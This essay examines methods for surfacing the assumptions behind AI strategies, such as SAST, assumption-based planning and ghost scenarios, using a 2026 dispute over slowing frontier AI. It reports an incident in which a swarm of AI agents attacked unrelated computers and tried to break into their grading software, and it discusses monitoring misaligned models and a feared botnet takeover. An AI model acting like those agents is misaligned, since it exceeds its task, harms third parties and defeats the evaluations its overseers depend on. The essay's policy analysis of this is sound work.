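# Surfacing stakeholder assumptions when choosing AI strategies under deep uncertainty

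## Assumptions, AI strategies and deep uncertainty

Surfacing assumptions means getting people to state the claims their plans depend on, so that they and their opponents can examine those claims before anyone acts on them. Planners in business and defence have had structured methods for this since at least the 1980s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate for these methods because governments, AI companies, researchers and the public are choosing strategies for it while they disagree about how fast it will advance, how it might go wrong, how other countries will respond and what would count as a good outcome. Much of that disagreement is unstated, as when people argue over whether to slow AI development without explaining the beliefs that make slowing down seem wise or foolish to them.

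### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wanted frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to improve those models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training.

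Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and also promised to admit evaluators (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Donald Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in a post that each laboratory should slow its own work when safety requires it and that none needs to wait for an industry-wide agreement (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

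Amodei made most of his premises explicit. He wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems now help to build their successors, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. As evidence of the danger, he cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He also believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The case for slowing down depends on that belief, since a slowdown is pointless if nobody can use the time. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the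 models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Trump's position requires fewer assumptions. He holds that the United States leads China, that this lead matters more than any benefit of a slowdown, and that the feared harms are unreal. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, quotes him calling the worries "a hoax". His beliefs about China and about the harms are separate reasons not to slow down. Someone who accepted Amodei's whole account of the danger could still side with Trump because of China, and someone who thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to slow down even without rivals.

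Zuckerberg argues that incentives will push labs to work on alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want of it. He expects customers to reject agents that ignore their instructions and courts to hold companies liable for harm, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (quoted by Hindustan Times in *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). He assumes, without saying so, that customers will see misbehaviour and punish it, but the OpenAI agents broke out of a test before any customer was involved. Liability might still cover such a case if the company could pay for the damage, but it may not be able to if Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars for a botnet is anywhere near right.

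Even the people who agreed with each other relied on different claims. Amodei thinks that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and needs government support, while Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported that Altman also fears two opposite failures: losing control of AI, and letting one company, person or country gather too much power through it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, also supported slowing down in a sense, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they *are* the frontier and could simply decline to build what scares them. That advice works only if no one else would soon take their place.

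### One government, three strategies

A hypothetical example makes these differences easier to handle. In it, one government must choose among three strategies for frontier AI: Pace, Accelerate and Resilience. The table shows what the government would do under each strategy and the main things it would have to believe.

| | Pace | Accelerate | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Slow frontier training until models pass outside checks | Remove barriers to building and using AI | Leave the pace alone and invest in defences |
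| Speed and danger | Capabilities are outrunning safety work, and more time would help | Severe failures are unlikely, or developers can fix them as they go | Harmful incidents will come at any pace, and society can absorb them |
| Rivals | They will slow down too, or cannot overtake during the delay | One that gets ahead gains a large and lasting advantage | Arriving first does not settle the contest |
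| Values | Avoiding catastrophe justifies waiting for the benefits | Early benefits and a national lead justify the added risk | Keeping options open justifies paying for defences that may go unused |

The example simplifies a lot. It leaves out a ban, although *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". It also treats the three strategies as rivals, though a government could pace its laboratories and harden its power grid in the same year, and Amodei wants to slow American developers while using export controls to hold back Chinese ones. Still, money and political attention are limited, and a government that has to put one strategy first must rely on the beliefs in that strategy's column.

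Resilience got little attention in September, but it has serious advocates at RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They argue that expecting the first country with AGI to hold an overwhelming and enduring advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resistant to disruption and build counters to AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that this plan is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

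Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, whatever safety devices engineers add. Jackson reasons that if AI agents enter such systems, damaging incidents will become routine, and a country's gain from AI will be what remains after subtracting the losses from those incidents. A country that develops advanced AI later than its rival could then overtake it over the following years by losing less to accidents.

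Jackson is unusually open about his assumptions. In all four of his scenarios, he assumes that advanced AI brings large benefits and varies only the type and severity of the risks. He sets aside who within a country gains and who loses. His argument is strongest in the middle of the range, where incidents are damaging but survivable. He thinks resilience matters more as the risks grow. That must be right up to a point, but his argument is less useful to a government that gives real weight to a catastrophe with no recovery than to one that expects a long series of serious but recoverable incidents.

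### What an assumption is, and five kinds of it

A strategy here is a set of actions that someone chooses now to reach stated goals for AI, with rules for changing those actions later. An assumption is a claim that the strategy treats as true, whether or not anyone has stated it. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the strategy or is affected by it, which includes far more people than the September exchange did. Superville and Tang mention Americans of both parties who worry about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use. These people have a stake in how fast companies build data centres and have their own assumptions, but no one in the quarrel between the chief executives and the president spoke for them.

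Assumptions differ in what could settle them, and people who miss this can argue for a long time without settling anything. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) distinguishes questions about the present effects of AI, whether AI caused them, its future effects, and what use of AI would be good. Adding questions of definition gives five kinds.

Amodei's statement that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer is a claim about present fact, so measurement can settle it, given access. The companies hold much of the evidence, which is a reason to want embedded evaluators whatever one thinks of pacing. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that even present effects are hard to assess when they are spread widely and unevenly across society.

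The botnet warning is a forecast that only time can settle. Until then, a government can look at the forecaster's record and reasoning. Amodei wrote that a swarm *could* be capable of the takeover in 6 to 12 months, that is, between March and September 2027. If no takeover happened in 2027, that would not prove him wrong, because a capability can exist without anyone using it. To score the forecast, somebody would have to specify a test of the capability in advance.

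Zuckerberg says that competition pushes laboratories towards safety, while Amodei says that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Both could be right about different companies. Comparing companies can provide evidence about these causal claims, ideally when the companies face different pressures but are otherwise alike. Zuckerberg's evidence is that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same. This single case, which he chose himself, is consistent with his claim but does not show what Meta would have done under weaker liability or a closer race.

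*Definition.* No observation can settle what a word should mean, but people can agree on a meaning and then work out what follows from it. "Pacing" has at least two meanings. For Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. A government could achieve one without the other. "Winning" is even less clearly defined. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Jackson notes that some analysts now doubt whether the race to AGI has a recognisable finish line. If it doesn't, the claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is hard to act on.

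Assumptions about value concern questions such as how long a delay in medical progress would be acceptable in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe. Amodei, who thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, is drawn to both sides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different question of value, whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Facts can inform such questions but not answer them. Whittlestone and Clarke accept that there may be no clear way to adjudicate between the views of different groups and cultures, so they look for ways of deciding that all sides would see as legitimate.

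Real arguments usually mix the kinds. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its four inputs are the gap in capability between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these inputs, the model produces one of four outcomes. In one, both players pause, and in another, both race. In a third, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which the modellers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

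The columnist places Amodei's essay in Subversion because Amodei assumes that China will not stop and asks for export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not change its view. The model has only two players, which is a crude picture of the world's AI developers, so it is weak evidence about what China would do. It does give a government that favours Pace a specific question to investigate, namely how dangerous China's leaders think advanced AI is.

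In November, Amodei (2026) gave a good example of stating an assumption together with its consequence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeated that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. Amodei's statement of the assumption is useful, and it would be more useful if he also said what evidence would change his belief.

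### Deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire knows from long records roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. It also has a sound idea of how fires start and a price for each loss, so it can calculate a premium. This is ordinary risk. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND use the term deep uncertainty for a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

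All three appeared in September. Amodei and Zuckerberg have different models of how competition affects safety. Trump says certain events will not happen, while Amodei thinks AI could be capable of one of them within a year. People who agreed on every fact and probability could still disagree about how much risk justifies how much delay, or about who should decide.

Longer-range forecasts also differ, but they are hard to compare because they cover different milestones. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the date would be later. The forecast also used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional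 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published two months earlier by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, gave forecasts for an automated coder, an AI system able to take over the programming work of an AI company. Its authors' medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030.

These are different events, so the twenty years between them do not measure the size of the disagreement. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and AGI on the institute's definition in 2050, and both forecasts would be right. Whether that gap is plausible depends on how automated programming affects the rest of AI research. If it speeds up all of that research, 2050 looks very late for AGI. If research then stalls for lack of computing power or good ideas, the two dates are compatible. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter in July 2026,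 reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will accelerate progress. Forecasters have no agreed model of this effect, and more surveys of dates will not provide one.

Averaging expert forecasts conceals what the choice of strategy depends on. A government can logically quantify its uncertainty this way and pick the strategy with the best expected result. But if it blended the two forecasts, which don't predict the same thing, into a single date around 2040, it would be preparing for a future that neither group described. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds the political objection that advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when the parties are sure to be surprised. He wants experts to work with several models at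 once, plan to learn, and join the public in looking for strategies that hold up across many futures, which is also the aim of robust decision making. All of this requires knowing what each party assumes.

Whether structured methods reveal assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden is an empirical question. Ordinary public argument already reveals quite a few. Bauschard, a blogger, published his questions about what "leading" means one day after Amodei's essay appeared, with no method beyond reading it closely. A workshop that takes weeks of officials' time should reveal more than this kind of reading does.

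Finding the assumptions behind a strategy may not improve the choice. A government could list every premise behind Pace and still choose Pace for its original reasons. Nobody can rerun 2026 under Accelerate to compare the outcomes, so anyone who claims that finding the assumptions improved the choice has to say what they measured instead.

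## How planning methods surface and challenge assumptions

In the late 1960s, business planners began writing down procedures for exposing assumptions. Mason (1969) argued in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* that a planning technique should expose the assumptions under a proposed plan so that managers can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. Mason thought that existing techniques often failed to do these things and proposed a dialectical one, in which people test a plan by arguing against it.

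He tried the approach on a strategic planning problem at RMK Abrasives and cited the results as evidence that it reveals assumptions. A manager would also want to know whether it improves plans, because a company can find all its assumptions and still end up with a worse plan. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin noted in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) that people in the few field studies had generally liked the method, but that nobody had shown it to produce better plans or results. In an early experiment reported in Cosier and Aplin's *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning* (1980), planners who used the method generally wrote worse reports.

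Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, kept Mason's emphasis on argument, holding that conflict is central to dealing with messy problems. Mitroff, Emshoff and Kilmann (1979), in *Assumptional Analysis*, developed his idea into a more systematic procedure. Mason, Mitroff and Barabba (1980), in *Creating the manager's plan book*, explained that a messy problem, unlike a proof in geometry, has no sure solution, and nobody can tell whether the planning method or the answer was the best available. Choosing an AI strategy fits this description well. The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that a planning method has failed, which benefits those who promote one.

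### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

This work led to a procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST). *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a summary from Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing, draws on Mason and Mitroff's 1981 book and divides the procedure into five phases.

An organiser first forms groups of six to eight people. Members of each group should get on with one another, but the groups should differ as much as possible in their knowledge and view of the problem. Each group takes a different policy option.

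The groups then meet separately. Each lists the stakeholders in its strategy and works out what it is assuming about them. Kilmann Diagnostics' *Assumptional Analysis* gives the most useful wording of the question: what would have to be true of this stakeholder for the group's conclusion to be right? Members write each assumption in the form that best supports the conclusion, even if it looks ridiculous, and judge later whether it is true.

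Working backwards from the conclusion also helps when participants don't want to reveal their assumptions. The blogger CSL4D, in *Strategic Assumption Surfacing and Testing (SAST)*, suspects that this reluctance is the method's weak point. An official who favours Accelerate because he hopes to work for an AI company will not say so. But he can still say what would have to be true for Accelerate to succeed, and his colleagues can examine those claims without knowing why he likes the strategy. If he leaves out a claim he knows is weak, somebody else has to notice the gap, which is one reason to have rival groups.

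In the third phase, each group supposes the opposite of each assumption and drops the assumption if that would make no significant difference. It then plots the remaining ones by importance and certainty. Groups that want finer rankings can have each member compare the assumptions in pairs, and the organiser combines the answers into weights. Important assumptions that the group considers certain become the basis of the strategy, while important but uncertain ones may need research. The group can usually drop unimportant assumptions.

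The groups come together in the fourth phase. A spokesperson for each group presents its plot, and the other groups may ask only clarifying questions until all have finished. Then the organiser puts every assumption on a single slide and opens the debate. Assumptions that everyone accepts become shared premises. The groups argue over the rest and may reword them.

During the final synthesis, anyone may propose an assumption that would resolve a remaining dispute. If the groups still disagree, they examine the data behind the disputed claim and the beliefs that connect the two, then list what they need to find out. The list goes into a planning book, along with the most critical issues, what is known about each, and the work under way to learn more. When the decision is due, the participants debate once more, settle on the best available set of assumptions and choose a policy that fits them.

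### The three strategies on the plot

Suppose the government that must choose between Pace, Accelerate and Resilience forms one group for each. The table shows a plausible result, including how each group might rate its own assumptions.

| Strategy | Stakeholder | What would have to be true | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Frontier laboratories | They obey an order to slow training | High | High |
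| Pace | Safety researchers | They can turn extra time into safer models | High | Low |
| Pace | Rival governments | They slow down too, or cannot overtake during the delay | High | Low |
| Pace | Customers | They put up with later releases | Low | High |
| Accelerate | Frontier laboratories | They can repair serious failures as these appear | High | Low |
| Accelerate | Rival governments | They would overtake during a delay and keep the lead | High | Low |
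| Accelerate | Residents near data centres | They do not block construction for long | High | Low |
| Resilience | Attackers | They cannot use AI to do more damage than society can absorb | High | Low |
| Resilience | Operators of power grids and hospitals | They install defences in time | High | Low |
| Resilience | Rival governments | They cannot turn an early lead into lasting dominance | High | Low |

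Listing stakeholders showed that Accelerate depends on the residents near data centres, who had no voice in the September dispute. A group that started from the speeches would probably have missed this.

Certainty on the plot means the group's own confidence, so a group can place a false assumption in its bedrock. The Pace group may have done this with its first row, because laboratories might obey the letter of an order to slow training while improving their models in other ways. People who have worked in a laboratory would be better judges of that than officials. The rival groups therefore need to see each other's plots, and at least some members should come from outside the government.

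Power is harder to deal with. If the minister's closest adviser sits in the Accelerate group, its junior members may rate his favourite assumption as certain even if they doubt it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from other industries and selects three. One is the Delphi method of collecting expert judgements, chosen partly because people can take part remotely and anonymously. Similarly, SAST groups could have each member place the assumptions on the plot anonymously before anybody speaks. That would protect the ratings, but the minister could still ignore them. Koessler and Schuett also say that companies need structures to ensure that risk assessments affect decisions, and governments need them too.

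### A conflict followed to the end

The Pace and Accelerate groups make contradictory assumptions about rival governments. When the spokespeople ask clarifying questions, they find that the Accelerate group assumes both that a rival would overtake during a delay and that it would then keep the lead. The Resilience group disputes only that the rival would keep the lead. The participants record that question in the planning book for research, then debate whether a rival would overtake.

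Everyone agrees to work with some invented numbers. The country is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and both have been advancing at the same speed. The Pace group wants to halve the speed of progress at the frontier for a year. If the rival keeps its current speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, leaving two months at the end of the year. On these numbers, the Pace group is right that the rival won't overtake.

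The Accelerate group replies that nobody knows the lead to within a few months. If it is really four months, the leader will lose it after eight months at half speed. The Pace group answers that the rival learns much by copying the leader and would slow down too, so the lead would last longer. The groups have now narrowed their argument to two researchable questions: how big the lead is and how much the rival's speed depends on the leader's. Exploratory modelling can repeat the calculation for many leads and delays.

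But the decision is due, so the groups negotiate. They agree on a reworded assumption, that the country is safe from being overtaken while its estimated lead is above four months. They then build a composite strategy on this assumption. The country would progress at half speed for up to a year, return to full speed if the lead falls to four months, and spend on defences throughout. All three groups can sign this because each gets something.

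In September, Amodei argued for pacing on the grounds that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A simple calculation shows that the compromise gains much less time. On the original estimate, the slowdown ends after eight months, when the lead has fallen to four months. Eight months at half speed delay the next generations of models by only four months. In this simple model, each month gained for safety shortens the lead by a month, so a government that wants a full extra year needs either a lead of more than a year or a rival that also slows down.

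So the composite strategy assumes that four extra months of safety work are worth having, an assumption none of the groups had proposed or examined. People who object that SAST blurs real conflicts fear this kind of result. *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)* (Gass and Harris, 2001) describes the aim of the joint debate as a compromise on assumptions from which a consensus strategy can follow. Compromise suits a dispute over how to divide a budget much better than a factual dispute, where the truth need not lie between the two positions and a half measure may have no effect.

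Here the groups would do better to record their disagreement about how many months of lead to give up for how many months of safety research. That is partly a question of values, which the minister has to answer and can be held accountable for. SAST allows issues to remain unresolved, but an organiser whose success depends on agreement has little reason to leave any open. A simple safeguard would be to put the composite strategy through the same procedure as the original three and ask each group whether its reasons still apply.

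### Assumption-based planning

SAST needs at least two competing strategies, but many organisations have only one, which they have already approved. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for such organisations, starting with the United States military. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls it a "post-planning" tool because it starts from an existing plan.

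The planner first lists the plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones, then picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it. Dewar illustrates the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. For a first date, the other person's availability is load-bearing and very vulnerable. For a spouse's birthday, it is still load-bearing but fairly safe.

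The remaining three steps produce signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. Shaping actions make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and joining an auto club for roadside help is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that an assumption has failed and ask what they would wish they had done earlier.

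For plans that run over several years, it is better to judge assumptions by their vulnerability than by their certainty, as SAST does. A group might be rightly confident that the laboratories obey the government today, but one election or one company's move abroad could change that within the planning period.

Dewar reports that the method has been used by all the main American armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district, universities and a Fortune 100 company. He says that a typical application identifies at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. One manufacturing company's plans assumed that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback when Dewar's team pointed this out in late 2000, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market turned before the company had properly done so. In 1987 the team found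 that a proposed military doctrine assumed a continuing American lead in long-range weapons, and the drafters changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead.

Dewar developed the method and chose these cases himself, and in the manufacturer's case the method revealed the right assumption too late to help much. He admits that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented. The cases do support his more modest claim that competent planners overlook important assumptions and recognise them when an outsider points them out.

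He also has a practical way to find assumptions that people won't or can't state. The analyst shows a newcomer the list of load-bearing assumptions and says these were all the team could think of. The newcomer often adds one that had seemed too obvious to write down.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

AI companies seldom print a numbered list of what their plans depend on. Google DeepMind has done so. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's technical plan for preventing severe harm from two sources: people who misuse AI, and misaligned systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. The plan covers AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It assumes that

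- developers will go on building frontier AI within the current paradigm;
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level;
- the timeline is uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible;
- AI that automates research could set off accelerating progress;
- progress will be roughly continuous, without big jumps in general capability when the inputs grow gradually.

After largely completing the first of Dewar's steps, a planner can ask which assumptions the plan really depends on and what would show that one of them was failing.

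Shah and colleagues assume that AI development will stay within the current paradigm, which they define as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding better algorithms. If progress stalls, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would much of the danger. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach. The assumption therefore matters much more in the second case, and the most valuable signpost would be a leading model whose gains come from none of the three ingredients. To detect a stall, a planner could watch the computing power used in the largest training runs, which they report has grown about fourfold a year. If it less than doubled in each of two consecutive years, that would be a warning.

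Events in 2026 suggest that AI progress has not stalled. Amodei reported faster progress, though he runs a company that sells AI. The September dispute does not show a paradigm shift either, because DeepMind's definition covers language models together with the tools and agent software that developers build around them. The definition is so broad that a gradual shift could happen without anyone agreeing that the signpost had appeared.

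*No human ceiling.* A suitable signpost would be AI systems in many fields levelling off near the standard of the best humans even as developers keep adding computation and data. Narrow systems passed that standard years ago. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an unofficial online summary of the paper, gives the best chess program's 2024 rating as 3643, compared with a human record of 2882. It is not yet known whether general systems will also surpass the best humans.

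DeepMind's plan depends less on this assumption than it appears to. The assumption mainly leads DeepMind to conclude that human overseers won't be enough and that AI will have to help supervise AI. Shah and colleagues point out in a footnote that AI with only human-level abilities could achieve more than people do if it ran at much greater scale and speed. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it is to supervise large numbers of fast agents, whether or not any one of them is more skilled than a good human hacker, so the problem would remain even if AI abilities stopped at human level.

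*Uncertain timelines.* DeepMind assumes that powerful AI may arrive by 2030, so it favours protections that it can quickly add to its current training methods over approaches that might give stronger theoretical guarantees but not be ready in time. The signpost that this assumption has failed would be agreement among forecasters, including those who have expected AI soonest, that powerful AI will not arrive by 2030. The forecasts of 2026 show no such agreement. Neither of the two forecasts compared earlier uses DeepMind's milestone, but the AI Futures Project still expects automated coders by about 2030, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI is compatible with a real chance of a much earlier date. If the assumption fails, DeepMind will have neglected slower and more thorough work that it had time for. The hedging action is to fund some of that work now.

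*Accelerating progress.* If AI speeds up AI research, people will have little time to notice problems and react. A signpost would be equal gains in capability taking less and less time while the number of human researchers stays about the same. Amodei says that something like this has begun, though the laboratory employees wrote in their open letter that its effect is hard to predict. Planners therefore have enough reason to treat acceleration as a present concern, even though the companies hold the data needed to determine how strong it is.

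DeepMind's response is that AI may take on more of the safety work. This illustrates Dewar's warning that a plan can create new assumptions. Shah and colleagues expect earlier, aligned systems to help align later ones, which they say is possible only through their first line of defence, training an aligned model. Their second line, which includes monitoring and access restrictions, is meant to contain a misaligned model, but it would have more trouble stopping that model from sabotaging research that humans can't easily check. If progress accelerates, the plan therefore depends on having an aligned system early enough. Shah and colleagues discuss this dependence but don't include it in their five assumptions, although it looks at least as load-bearing and vulnerable as any of them.

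The assumption of *approximate continuity* allows DeepMind to test its methods on today's models and find the flaws before the stakes rise. The authors think a single jump from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring a major problem they had failed to foresee. The signpost that this assumption is failing is a large jump in general capability without a matching increase in computation or research effort.

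Amodei's claim of drastically faster progress doesn't meet that test, because Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to inputs and place no limit on progress per month. But research effort, one of those inputs, now includes work by AI systems. An analyst who leaves that work out will mistake a feedback loop for a jump. If analysts include it, they can attribute almost any surge to more input after the fact, so no evidence could count against the assumption. This signpost is therefore useful only if someone decides in advance how to measure research effort. Developers can also shape the outcome by scaling up their models in smaller steps and testing each one. DeepMind's monitoring and access controls are a hedge because they should limit the harm from a misaligned model even if testing missed the problem.

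### Expert maps of warning signs

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed something close to signposts for AI some years before this, in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They complained that surveys of when experts expect an AI milestone can't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They suggested drawing a causal map instead and using it to find "canaries", early warning signs named after the birds that alerted coal miners to bad air.

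The organisers interview experts about the limitations of today's systems and turn each one into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know, for example asking machine learning researchers about the limits of methods they use every day. A group of experts then draws arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A milestone is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows or forms a bottleneck on the way to something important. To watch for AI that manipulates voters, for example, the organisers might interview people who run online political campaigns. If these people said that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language specialists would map the steps towards more convincing bots.

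Drawing the arrows makes people commit to assumptions about how AI develops that would otherwise stay vague. It also shows when experts with the same forecast expect different routes to it, or when experts who expect the same route have different forecasts.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the idea on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. They drew the map themselves, so the trial didn't test whether a group of experts could agree on one. They identified three candidate canaries from the map: representations that keep separate concepts apart, flexible memory, and the ability to posit unseen things in a scene, such as another person's intention.

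The first candidate shows how a signpost can be hard to use. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that grammar, among other abilities, depends on such representations. Language models now write grammatical sentences, so either they have acquired the representations or grammar doesn't depend on them. Their sentences alone aren't enough to tell which. An official who has to act on a signpost needs one they can observe from outside the system.

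The authors call their method a prototype and acknowledge two risks: a wrong map would draw attention to the wrong research, and a good one might help developers by showing them what to work on next. Canaries are also useful only if some time passes between the warning and the event. Every signpost for AI relies on this assumption, which accelerating progress would undermine.

### Ghost scenarios

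Two companies have recently tried a faster way of finding and challenging assumptions, described in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues. Planners first bring out what the paper calls the ghost scenario, the future that senior managers already expect and on which the company has based its investments. They then write plausible scenarios that contradict it.

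Fazer, a Finnish food company, had earlier asked what would happen if its sales or margins fell sharply, but its planners decided that these questions focused too much on the company and too little on the world around it. They interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed the business held. In March 2024, 20 senior people spent two days working on eight of these assumptions. A month later the team had about six scenarios, and it dropped a few. In one scenario, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer depends on and countermeasures failed. Until then, the company had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting its emissions.

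Unum Limited, a British provider of employee insurance, did the exercise between January and March 2025. Its executives largely expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting employment. At a one-day workshop, the planners handed out cards with opposite claims, for example that AI creates highly skilled jobs and that it displaces workers on a large scale. Groups then had to build a believable chain of events from the cards to the year 2040. The three resulting alternatives to the ghost scenario tested assumptions about demand for workers and government intervention in the labour market.

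Both companies used language models to find material and draft the scenarios. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time to produce the narratives and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. They report that managers questioned parts of their strategies that they had taken for granted. Two of the four authors work for these companies, and the study did not compare the companies with one that planned in the usual way. It is evidence that the method is practical to use and that its users liked it, but it does not show whether the method led to better strategies.

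Senior managers at both companies also helped choose which assumptions the planners would challenge. That keeps the exercise relevant to decision-makers, but it lets them protect the assumption they least want to discuss.

The idea also applies to governments. A government that has never announced an AI strategy still has a ghost scenario, and an outside analyst could reconstruct much of it from the budget. If the government pays for data centres but spends nothing on defending hospitals against AI-enabled attacks, it is assuming that such attacks will be rare or that somebody else will deal with them.

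### Strategic red teaming and premise governance

Two proposals from 2026 deal more directly with power and premature decisions, but neither has been trialled. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes that company boards commission an independent red team to challenge the assumptions behind any major commitment to AI. The team would test the reasoning of the people who want to buy or deploy the system, including their assumptions about suppliers, costs, regulation and who is accountable for mistakes. Most red teams instead try to break into a system or provoke a model into bad behaviour.

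The team gives each assumption one of six grades: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. A board shouldn't base a decision on an assumption that is merely asserted. "Unknown" covers withheld evidence, and Janssen treats this grade as a finding in its own right. That would be useful in the dispute over pacing, where the laboratories hold much of the evidence on the speed of progress. If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that Amodei argues too little for his belief that AI can be built safely, that belief would probably count as asserted.

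Janssen's rules for keeping a red team independent address the problem of power more seriously than any of the other methods do. The executives responsible for the strategy must not narrow the team's scope, and they may correct factual errors but not soften or delete findings. The team reports directly to a committee of the board and must have no financial interest in whether the strategy goes ahead. Janssen concedes that a red team can still become dependent on the organisation it reviews. For a national AI strategy, the team might report to a parliamentary committee instead, though one with a government majority would not be very independent.

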